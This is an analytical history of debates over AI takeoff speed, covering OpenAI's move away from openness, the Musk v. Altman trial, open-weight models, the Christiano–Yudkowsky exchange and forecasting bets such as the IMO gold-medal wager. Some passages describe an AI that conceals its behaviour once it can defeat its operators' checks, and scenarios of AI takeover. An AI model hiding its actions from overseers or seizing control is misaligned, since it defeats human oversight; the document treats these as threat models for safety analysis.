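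OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about what progress in AI would need. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was held back more by a lack of key ideas than by a lack of large computer clusters. By June 2017 he reported that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory could use had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A month later he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was a real chance of "waking up to AGI". That is close to the hard takeoff that Alexander's argument depended on.

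Nine days after that email, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed turning to a for-profit company in 2018 and to a government project at some later date.

These emails contain several reasons for OpenAI to become less open: AGI might arrive abruptly, foreign governments might take the research, and investors would want back the money spent on hardware. The need to repay investors favours secrecy in almost any scenario, so it is hard to tell how much the threat model contributed. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk.

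OpenAI's public wording moved in the same direction. On an early mission page, probably from the second half of 2017 because it gives a staff of 60, OpenAI promised to distribute the *benefits* of AGI as widely and evenly as possible, whereas in 2015 its founders had wanted to distribute AI itself. The new wording matched what Sutskever had told Musk privately. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had recommended dividing research in much the same way.

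OpenAI applied this in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI said it worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and impersonations at scale. It did not suggest that GPT-2 could take off. GPT-2 was the first model OpenAI conspicuously held back, and the reason was misuse by malicious people, whom Altman had expected many widely shared AIs to restrain.

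### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and first sued it in 2024. At the trial in spring 2026, he testified that the "open" in the company's name "represents open source" (Robertson, 2026). His lawyer told the jury that OpenAI's 2022 deal with Microsoft had broken every commitment the company had made to Musk and the world, including its commitment to open source (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

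In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) quoted emails from January 2016 as proof that Musk never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. Sutskever had written about not sharing the science, and Musk had replied "Yup". The quotation ends just before Sutskever mentions recruitment. The omitted clause makes early openness look partly like a hiring tool that OpenAI always meant to stop using.

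OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Musk on the witness stand about the "yup" and asked whether his company, xAI, had made its advanced Grok models open source. Musk replied, "No, but it will." Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported this exchange and also reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that expert evidence would not go into catastrophe or extinction. The jury therefore heard little about the scenario discussed in the 2016 emails.

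Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified about the February 2018 staff meeting on Musk's departure, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Achiam understood Musk to want AGI built very fast because he was afraid of what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him that racing was reckless. He testified that nobody knew at the time whether an AI left running overnight could improve itself enough to take over the world, or whether that was science fiction. Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam was recalling this eight years later and held more than $50 million of OpenAI stock, so his account needs some caution. If it is accurate, Musk and Achiam had the same disagreement as Altman and Alexander, with Musk worried that AGI would have the wrong owner and Achiam worried about a hard takeoff.

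OpenAI's lawyers defended its decision to remove "open source" from its official statement of purpose in 2022 by saying that it didn't want to accelerate competitors. That reason is consistent with both worry about a race to AGI and a company's ordinary interest in protecting its product.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but KTVU reports that the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, and that Musk planned to appeal. Because the ruling was about timing, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

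### Open weights in 2026

The argument about openness now concerns *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and retrain them. Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an industry letter supporting these models. More than a hundred companies signed it, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, though it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. The industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year, so Anthropic's position is unclear.

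Supporters of openness have kept most of Altman's case from 2015. They still fear that a few owners will control AI, although they now worry less about a world dictator than about ordinary people depending on what a handful of companies permit. They also still say, as Altman told Levy, that good people with AI can defend themselves against bad people with AI. Critics still object that release is irreversible. A developer can train a model to refuse to hack, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it to hack again.

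Alexander is now neutral. He writes that the best open models have trailed the closed frontier by about six months for several years, and he expects this to continue. If the leading companies learn to control their systems, they will have about six months' warning before an open model becomes equally dangerous. If they don't, hobbyists won't be the main problem. This is roughly his answer for the case he left out in 2015, where progress is gradual and control is hard.

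He also explains that he and other critics wrongly pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it become a frontier laboratory. They did not yet know how much computing power training would take. In practice, people who download a model can use it but can't improve it enough to compete. Sutskever had been slightly ahead of the critics on this point, since the villain in his 2016 email needed an overwhelming amount of hardware.

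Dr. Amoral has mostly been priced out, so the nearer worry is Dr. Evil, or at least criminals who want help with hacking or biological weapons. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends waiting, because he expects small disasters to come before large ones. He argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and that governments will clamp down after the first few deaths. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning, and would put political effort into that risk in advance.

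He concedes the main weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, and the first one anyone notices could be very large. He thinks this unlikely, because better tools should also tempt more people to try, and because hacking alone would probably alarm governments. But his advice still depends on the speed of AI progress, as it did in 2015.

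## 2018–2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI would advance

Alexander's advice to wait for small disasters works only if AI's effects grow in steps that people can notice and react to. Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018) makes the best-known case that they will. Yudkowsky answered him on the chat service Discord in September 2021, first with a running commentary on the essay and then in a live argument. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript that autumn. They continued a week later with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, and the three also published these conversations.

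Hanson had thought it too early to spend heavily on AI risk. Christiano worked on alignment for a living, and he thought that creating new competitors with different goals was an easy way to ruin the future. Yudkowsky shared that fear, so his dispute with Christiano better isolates the effect of a difference in scenario than his 2008 dispute with Hanson did.

### The output-doubling test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output was growing by 3–4% a year when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the test, so even a "slow" takeoff means several years of growth at about five times the usual rate. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before the first two-year doubling (41% a year).

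Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, but the records for that case are sparse. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years. This is some reason to doubt that one will happen, though people who expect a fast takeoff already think AI will be unlike anything in that time.

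The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. Christiano meant that AI would have *larger* effects earlier, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy by the time superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect both superintelligence and the large effects to come later. Both descriptions are accurate, but Christiano's counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky's counts forward from today. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, since newcomers hear "slow" as a forecast of longer timelines.

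A simple model shows how a "slow" takeoff might still look fast. In the model, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
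| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in year 5. This takeoff narrowly counts as slow, even though an economist would have seen nothing unusual in year 1. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast.

### The argument from competition

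Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be enormously valuable. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much for an AI that only transformed the world, and profited from it until the better one arrived. If many companies are looking for profits like that, they will build enough intermediate systems that AI improves in small steps rather than one large one.

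In the first conversation, Christiano also expected investment in AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars before transformative AI arrived, so a newcomer would have to outdo an entire industry. He thought large jumps happen when a big laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that by then no important problem would be so neglected. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

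Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He told Cotra and Yudkowsky that the time an AI would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help probably falls along a smooth curve, and he guessed that it halves each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. On that guess, an AI that needs two years would exist about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would have finished long before the faster one was built. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years ahead.

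Even in Christiano's version, progress becomes abrupt at the end. He expected AI to take over AI research when it could do the work about as fast as the human researchers, who might be doubling AI's output every year. The next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so the whole series would take one year.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky conceded that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so. As with the chain of improvements in his 2008 argument, a reaction in which each neutron releases 0.999 more on average dies out, while one at 1.001 can keep growing. He thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come a month or an hour before one that was great at it, rather than the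 several years Christiano expected.

Some thresholds come from the AI's situation. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it can act without being caught, so a small improvement in its ability to hide can completely change its behaviour.

Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to name a predecessor that had 95% of an invention's ideas and 10% of its impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used almost all the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. But Bitcoin's own history supports Christiano's view that innovations start small and matter once an industry has formed around them. It was worth almost nothing for its first two years and grew from there.

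Yudkowsky's main example was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano had replied to it in advance in 2018. He wrote that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so there was no reason for it to produce an animal with a tenth of humanity's impact on the way to humans. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so he argued that they will find general intelligence while it is still weak and then improve it step by step. Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Humans prove that in some designs a small change opens up many new abilities at once, he argued, and AI developers might come across such a design too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, took Yudkowsky's side. He wrote that driving fast towards a cliff won't cushion the fall, in comments he published with Bensinger and Yudkowsky.

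Cotra tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could settle. She asked Yudkowsky what would follow if humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, with no important new algorithm. He said that would be a pretty different world, where intelligence was less dangerous by default. Christiano said he thought the difference was mostly size. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can, so something other than size must have been missing. Christiano replied that elephants need much of their brain to run a big body, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, so whatever was special had begun well before humans.

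Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms improved between dinosaurs and humans, but hadn't argued the same for chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model didn't require the second improvement. If humans have a larger version of the same brain, the chimpanzee case no longer shows that a new algorithm is needed. But it still shows that making the same kind of brain a few times larger can take a species from using sticks to landing on the moon, and Christiano's argument depends on both technology and its impact growing smoothly.

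### Regulation and secrets

Yudkowsky expected people to learn almost nothing about AI progress from world output. In his main scenario, output grows about 5% a year until everyone dies within a few seconds. Weaker AI might exist before then, but he expected governments to keep it from doing much. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting it approved. The laws that stop people from building houses would also apply to an AI that could build them. He also thought a self-driving car that could handle 99% of situations would be nearly worthless, because it would still encounter the other 1%.

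Cotra and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They expected early growth to come from chips, data centres, factories, robots, solar panels and research, where regulators interfere less, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to allow it. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He would count even a 10% rise in world output as part of a takeoff if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled.

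The argument about regulation weakens Christiano's test more than his theory. Output could stay flat because AI was useless until the last moment, or because it was very useful but nobody had permission to use it. Both cases count as fast under the test. Christiano said his main update from the first conversation was along these lines. He had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere should also expect hugely profitable AI products to do the same. Yudkowsky didn't expect such products, partly because of regulators.

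The next day, Yudkowsky objected to the competition argument itself. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that can be known but that few people know yet. Christiano's argument, he wrote, leaves no room for secrets about how to build advanced AI. On that argument, nobody can spend a billion dollars on the right path before others have spent a hundred million on it, because everyone already knows which path is right. He compared this with a world in which companies had correctly worked out the profits from mRNA vaccines and built factories for them before Covid, which real companies had not done. He accepted that the first path to advanced AI might happen to lie in the middle of a crowded industry, but he refused to assume this by default. This seems to be his strongest reply, because competition smooths out only the steps that competitors can see, and Christiano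 gave no separate argument that they would see all of them.

### Two precedents

Christiano and colleagues examined the record of Go programs in unusual detail. According to Christiano, the programs had improved by about one "stone" a year since 1980 (a stone is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks), and by 2012 the best were strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional came about four years later and was four or five stones better, almost exactly on the trend. With more computing power, it could surpass the best humans. Its self-taught successor then gained another eight stones or so. Christiano at first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend.

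Yudkowsky worried that someone might have chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they make the curve smooth, so he asked about Elo ratings, which measure how often one player beats another. DeepMind's conversion counts a stone as 230 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 79% of the time. Christiano redid the calculation in Elo and found that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, while the final system stood about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and for self-play inflating the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead.

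So his estimate roughly doubled once somebody questioned it, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that trends look smoothest in hindsight. Yudkowsky also wondered why, if the graphs had made the result so predictable, forecasters with excellent records had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But Christiano had taken his trend from a graph drawn in 2014, before any of this happened, and it correctly predicted roughly when programs would catch up with humans, though not how far ahead they would get. Yudkowsky also volunteered what he considered the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff, which is that AlphaGo lost one of its games against Lee, as a program that had leapt straight over the human range would not have done.

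By the end they mostly agreed on how AI had progressed in Go, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Christiano thought Go AI had improved suddenly because hardly anyone had been working on it, so a large, well-funded team could make years of progress at once. He expected that no valuable area of research would be so neglected by the time of advanced AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies had been spending billions on better software, yet about 15 people with Google's hardware had been nearly alone in working on the part that mattered.

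Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky learned much from the history of chess engines. Christiano's theory implies a smaller jump in chess, because programmers had competed over engines for decades. He produced a list of the best ratings by year. Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion, but guessed that the curve would jump at Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off and jump again when DeepMind's programs arrived. Christiano didn't know how much neural networks had added, because the list stopped too soon after engines adopted them.

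The atomic bomb was Yudkowsky's best historical example of a sudden advance, and Christiano agreed that it was more extreme than almost any other technology. But he thought even the bomb was less sudden than what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The Manhattan Project took years and, he estimated, tens of billions of dollars. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the project took a couple of percent of the American share. After a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars, he said, the bomb became a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, though not an insane one.

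Yudkowsky had already remarked that anyone can make the atomic bomb look ordinary by plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of per bomb. He was right that the choice of axis determines whether progress looks sudden, and the same is true for aeroplanes. A graph of powered flight shows a step in 1903, because the Wright brothers' earlier machines were gliders. A graph of passengers or cargo shows nothing that year and a long climb afterwards. Christiano was asking when a technology starts to matter to the economy, while Yudkowsky was asking when it starts to work. Yudkowsky's graph is the relevant one if an AI can do its damage as soon as it works, without customers or factories.

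### What each picture implies

Neither Christiano's nor Yudkowsky's fear of AI depended much on the speed of takeoff. Christiano told Cotra and Yudkowsky that the basic reason to be afraid of misaligned AI was almost unrelated to it. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die even if he lost the argument about speed. He imagined this happening after a language model persuaded voters to open borders and allow housebuilding, and world output doubled in four years, so that the takeoff counted as slow.

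Speed makes much more difference to how people should prepare. Christiano said that a fast takeoff was a big reason for preparing in advance. In a slow takeoff, developers will have years to try their safety methods on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. They may also invent many of those methods without prompting from safety researchers. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* applies the phrase "futurism, not a proposal" to a scheme associated with Christiano, in which people use AI assistants to help train more capable assistants. Developers would probably use something like this scheme whether or not safety researchers recommended it, so the researchers should ask what they can add to what developers would do anyway.

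Yudkowsky expected tests on weaker systems to give misleading results. In the comments that Bensinger and colleagues published, he describes an AI that at first plots against its operators openly, because it hasn't realised that it should hide this. The operators try one method after another to train the plotting away, until they find one that still works on the most capable system they can safely check. When they apply it to a system that is good enough at hiding to defeat the check, it fails. This argument would hold even in a slow takeoff. A few more years would help researchers build better ways of looking inside the AI, but an AI's decision to start hiding could be sudden even if its abilities grew smoothly.

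They also disagreed about how people would respond to warnings. Christiano wrote in 2018 that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which had by then killed about 600,000 Americans without changing how the country's institutions worked. He thought an AI would have to kill a lot of people very quickly before regulators would even shorten vaccine approval. After a smaller disaster, he expected agencies to ask for bigger budgets and do whatever was easiest. Because this is a belief about governments, Yudkowsky would still have been pessimistic about incremental policy even if Christiano had persuaded him about takeoff.

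Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. This is a version of the overhang argument in which the jump comes from a new willingness to use AI, not from unused chips. A rule that held AI back for a while could therefore produce the sudden jump he otherwise thought improbable. Yudkowsky expected something close to a sudden jump in any case, so on his view the same rule would do much less harm.

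An essay from the Global Priorities Project distinguishes between technical researchers and people choosing an overall strategy. Technical researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff even if they think it unlikely, because early work matters most in that case. People choosing a strategy shouldn't assume one, because their choices can change how likely it is. For instance, publicising the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage somebody to build a self-improving system.

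A slow takeoff also doesn't guarantee a balance of power. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* accepts, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. It still gives at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to. A lead of a year or two was small in the original Industrial Revolution, but at 100 times the speed it would be equivalent to a lead of a century or more.

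### Looking for the crux

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried hard to identify the belief that divided them, and they and their friends proposed several candidates. The obvious one was world output, but Yudkowsky said that caring about it felt alien to him and that some other crux probably lay behind all the talk about it. They agreed that Christiano thought in terms of industries and Yudkowsky in terms of innovations. This describes the difference fairly well but is hard to test, because almost any technology starts as an innovation and later becomes an industry.

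Cotra described the disagreement more precisely, in terms of how long an AI would take to become a superintelligence if left to itself. For present-day AI that time is infinite, because it would never get there, but at some point the time becomes finite. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

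Tallinn thought the main disagreement was about the shape of the space of possible minds. He pictured Yudkowsky's view as a pit, where an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve itself catastrophically. He wrote that the other camp might accept that the pit exists but would expect a slow, messy descent with many chances to steer. He and Yudkowsky divided the process into a slide, an edge and a fall. Yudkowsky said the slide could take months or maybe a couple of years, and that he couldn't predict much about it. He was confident only that the fall wouldn't take years. Tallinn objected that humans had been near the edge for about 100,000 years without going over, which puts some limit on how sharp the edge can be.

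Tallinn's picture explains much of the frustration. Christiano mostly discussed the slide, about which Yudkowsky made few firm predictions, and most of what Yudkowsky was sure of would happen after the edge, when no one could collect on a bet. Both expected existing trends to continue in the near term. Christiano said he could accept that their central disagreement had no observable consequences, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that events like AlphaGo had proved him right. After further discussion, they found one question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which their forecasts clearly differed.

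Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a good argument, as it had been with Hanson. Yudkowsky had just been debating Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, and much of that debate was about how far to trust abstract arguments about intelligence. Christiano and Yudkowsky each accused the other of being too abstract. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete description of an AI that could double the world economy in four years but couldn't be scaled up into something that ended the world, and said he had never been given one. Christiano said he hadn't been given what he wanted, which was predictions that could be proven wrong before the world ended.

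They also had trouble understanding each other. In 2018 Christiano wrote that he didn't feel he really understood the case for a fast takeoff. Three years later Yudkowsky said he couldn't restate the argument of one passage in the essay in a form Christiano would recognise, and told him he didn't know what Christiano's view predicted. Cotra, who was present for the second conversation, wasn't sure that Yudkowsky expected the technology itself to advance much more suddenly than Christiano did. She thought they might disagree mostly about how much effect the earlier systems would have. A reader who tried to predict Yudkowsky's answer to a question about takeoff warned that many of the details were probably wrong.

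## 2021–2026: Bets from the takeoff debate and what later evidence shows

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they gave clearly different odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians from each country attempt six very hard problems. The two men settled on this question only because they couldn't agree on anything closer to the takeoff debate.

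### Why a bet was hard to find

In the conversations that Christiano and colleagues published, he and Yudkowsky found few near-term events to bet on because both expected existing trends to continue for a while. Yudkowsky also spread his probabilities widely. He said it would be very hard to name anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought only 25% likely, because the future isn't that easy to predict.

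Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

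Christiano offered a bet at 25% that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear there was no time left for four such years, for instance if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. But he could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano admitted that a bet that paid out only then was "kind of unsatisfying".

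### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made a bet with Yudkowsky about extinction (Caplan 2017). In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The upfront payment let Yudkowsky benefit from the bet if he was right, since he could not collect winnings after the world ended.

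The terms describe a fairly specific threat model. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, because the bet covers only AI that nobody controls. The terms don't specify speed, so a takeover would count the same whether it took an afternoon or ten years.

It is hard to infer a probability of doom from the bet, because the break-even probability depends on how much someone discounts later money. Someone who didn't discount it would gain from taking Yudkowsky's side only if the chance of doom was above 50%. At a discount rate of 2% a year, they would gain if it was above about 35%. At 5.5%, the $200 due in 2030 is worth no more than the $100 received in 2017, so they would break even with no chance of doom. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay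 below 5.5%.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. That seems right, and a pessimist who could borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead. Sumner allowed that the bet might still be useful for putting two well-known people on record. But Yudkowsky replied that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view on his part. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world surviving.

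Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports making a second bet nine years later, paying Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Colburn had less than four years to repay, so he accepted a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, which is better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's acceptance was. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has less force against someone who gives doom a 30% chance, because that person will probably have to repay the debt.

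Another of Caplan's bets is about economic output rather than extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the funder Holden Karnofsky bets on a change in world output so large that he thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Caplan agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AIs building things in space. The bet tests whether AI will transform the economy, which Caplan doubts. It is less useful for settling the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expected some kind of transformation.

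### The Olympiad forecast

The forecast began with the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Yudkowsky first gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would succeed. He then noticed that the rules required the AI to be open source before the contest, which he thought might prevent a win on a technicality, so he restated his forecast as a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

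Christiano at first thought that success at the IMO by 2025 was out of reach for AI. He had competed at the IMO, and he later called this reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he gave a 4% chance that at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". He gave an 8% chance of a gold medal.

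Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, stated both forecasts and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They staked no money, but if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a measure of how much more seriously people should take his forecasts. A silver medal would earn him nothing, because Christiano thought silver or bronze much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

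The difference between "end of 2025" and "before the IMO" caused confusion for years. The Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano explained there that he would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had won gold on that year's problems. He would have put the probability at about 10% if AIs could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December.

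### The results of July 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and it needed two to three days of computation. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of the company's Gemini model had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

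OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) points out that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI ran its own test of an experimental model and published the proofs.

Christiano's terms were unusually detailed, so it is possible to check them one at a time.

| Christiano's terms | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
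| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Five | Five |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Grading that looks defensible | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree |
| No changes to the system after seeing the problems | Announced 21 July | Announced 19 July |

The last term is the hardest for an outsider to check. The IMO confirmed that Google's proofs were correct but did not examine the system that wrote them. Christiano had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week, and both companies did. He had ruled out making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best one, but a system could explore many approaches at once, as Google's did, if it chose between them automatically and kept within the time limit.

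The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simply comparing such results with those of students. In remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he imagines a team leader who rewrites the questions, lets six students work together, submits only their best answer and quietly withdraws if they fail. Each change makes a medal easier to get. Tao declined to comment on any results whose methods the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. His objection is a good reason to be cautious about ranking the two models, but Christiano had already decided what help to allow.

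Neither company had released its model to the public, so neither would have met the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. But Yudkowsky had excluded that rule from the start, and Christiano's list doesn't include it. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's 2022 post, Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve as yes.

Christiano's other forecast held up, because neither model solved problem six, the hardest of 2025 under his rule. He had mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, so Mowshowitz thought the overall result was "not super clear cut". But Yudkowsky never gave a probability that AI would solve the hardest problem, so their forecasts on that question can't be compared.

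### What the medal was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the *likelihood ratio*, the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the other's, is 2. An observer who began with even odds on whose view of AI was better would move to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or about 67% to 33%. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the observer would have moved only to about 52% to 48%.

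A single bet like this provides very little evidence. Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the outcome doubled the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If the event hadn't happened, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by about an eighth of a bit. If such events happened 16% of the time, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 bits per bet, or about 0.05. An observer who started with even odds would need, on average, nearly 90 independent bets like this to reach 20:1. Christiano wished they had more bets, and wrote in the comments, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

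Doubling the odds may still be too large an update. One reader suggested multiplying them by about 1.05, because neither man had thought about the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed. One man had spent a few hours on it and the other less, so the bet may be weak evidence about whose model of AI is better.

Christiano also said in advance how he would update, which few participants in these disputes have done. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second multiplies them by about 2.3. He added that he would update less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as later happened.

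A change of that size could affect strategy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, treats a slower expected takeoff as a reason to spend less effort on getting every technical detail right beforehand and more on being able to steer governments and companies. By that reasoning, someone who went from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff should shift some effort toward technical preparation.

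A mathematics medal may be weak evidence about takeoff, and Christiano listed several reasons to think so. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so his theory already allowed sudden progress there, as it had in Go. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the field had little economic importance. One reader of the post complained that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

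The bet's outcome also depended on how soon AI would become capable, not just how suddenly. Christiano was uneasy about the bet because he thought most people in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%. A gradualist who expected fast progress and put it at 30% would have beaten Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. So the medal is evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but only weak evidence that progress will become discontinuous.

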